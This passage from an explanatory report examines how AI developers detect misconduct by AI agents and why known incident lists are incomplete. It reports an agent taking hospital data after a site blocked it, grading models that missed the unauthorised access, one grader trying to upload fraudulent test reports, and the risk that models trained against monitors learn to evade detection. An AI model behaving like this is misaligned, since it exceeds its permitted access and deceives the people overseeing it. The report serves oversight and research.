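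Software that grades an agent's answers does not reliably catch misconduct either. In one of OpenAI's June cases, an agent took hospital data from a government website after the site had blocked it. Financiarul reports that the model grading the agent's work marked some answers right and others wrong but did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. In an incident on October 6, the grading model itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of test results.

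If training penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to avoid detection instead of the misbehaviour, a risk that hospitals and airports do not face. Anthropic says it modified its monitor for training to avoid this incentive, but it has not published a test of whether the change works.

### Incidents missing from the list

For the incidents that developers have described in detail, the evidence was usually already in the logs. Better logging would not have solved the problem at either Anthropic or OpenAI. At Anthropic, the evidence had been there for about three months before anyone searched for it. At OpenAI, staff and security tools had noticed some of it, but nobody had connected the findings.

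However, this pattern partly reflects how developers found the incidents. A search of the logs can find only events that left evidence there, so the known cases cannot show what share of all incidents leave a usable record. Harm like the loss of the colleague's measurements, where every logged step looked normal, would probably not appear on any of these lists.

Long delays in detection also distort when incidents seem to have happened. Suppose agents cause ten incidents every month and a developer takes three months to find each one. At the end of September, the developer would know about the incidents up to June but none since, and an observer might conclude that they had stopped. OpenAI's known cases are concentrated in May and June, which could reflect a real peak, the period its reviewers searched most thoroughly, or later incidents that it has yet to find. Recent incidents also make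 detection look faster than it is, because one from late September could appear on a list published in early October only if someone had found it within days.

The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly people search for them. In *Scoop*, an article for Axios, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents by late September. The companies had only just started searching on this scale, so the increase since July does not show that agents had become more dangerous. A developer that has disclosed no incidents does not necessarily have safer agents either, since it may not have searched its logs or may not have disclosed what it found.

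The affected organisations are also an incomplete source. Hugging Face is a technology company, and the attack on it involved thousands of actions over several days. The organisations that Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing. A smaller intrusion at a company without a security team might never come to light unless the developer found it.

An independent search would better show how many incidents the developers miss. According to The Decoder, METR has called for outside investigators to be able to run classifiers over training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred. If two teams searched the same logs independently, the overlap between their lists would give a rough estimate of the total, as in Jha and colleagues' hospital study. The estimate would leave out events that can't be recognised from the developer's logs. Investigators would have to look for those in the records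 of the affected organisations.
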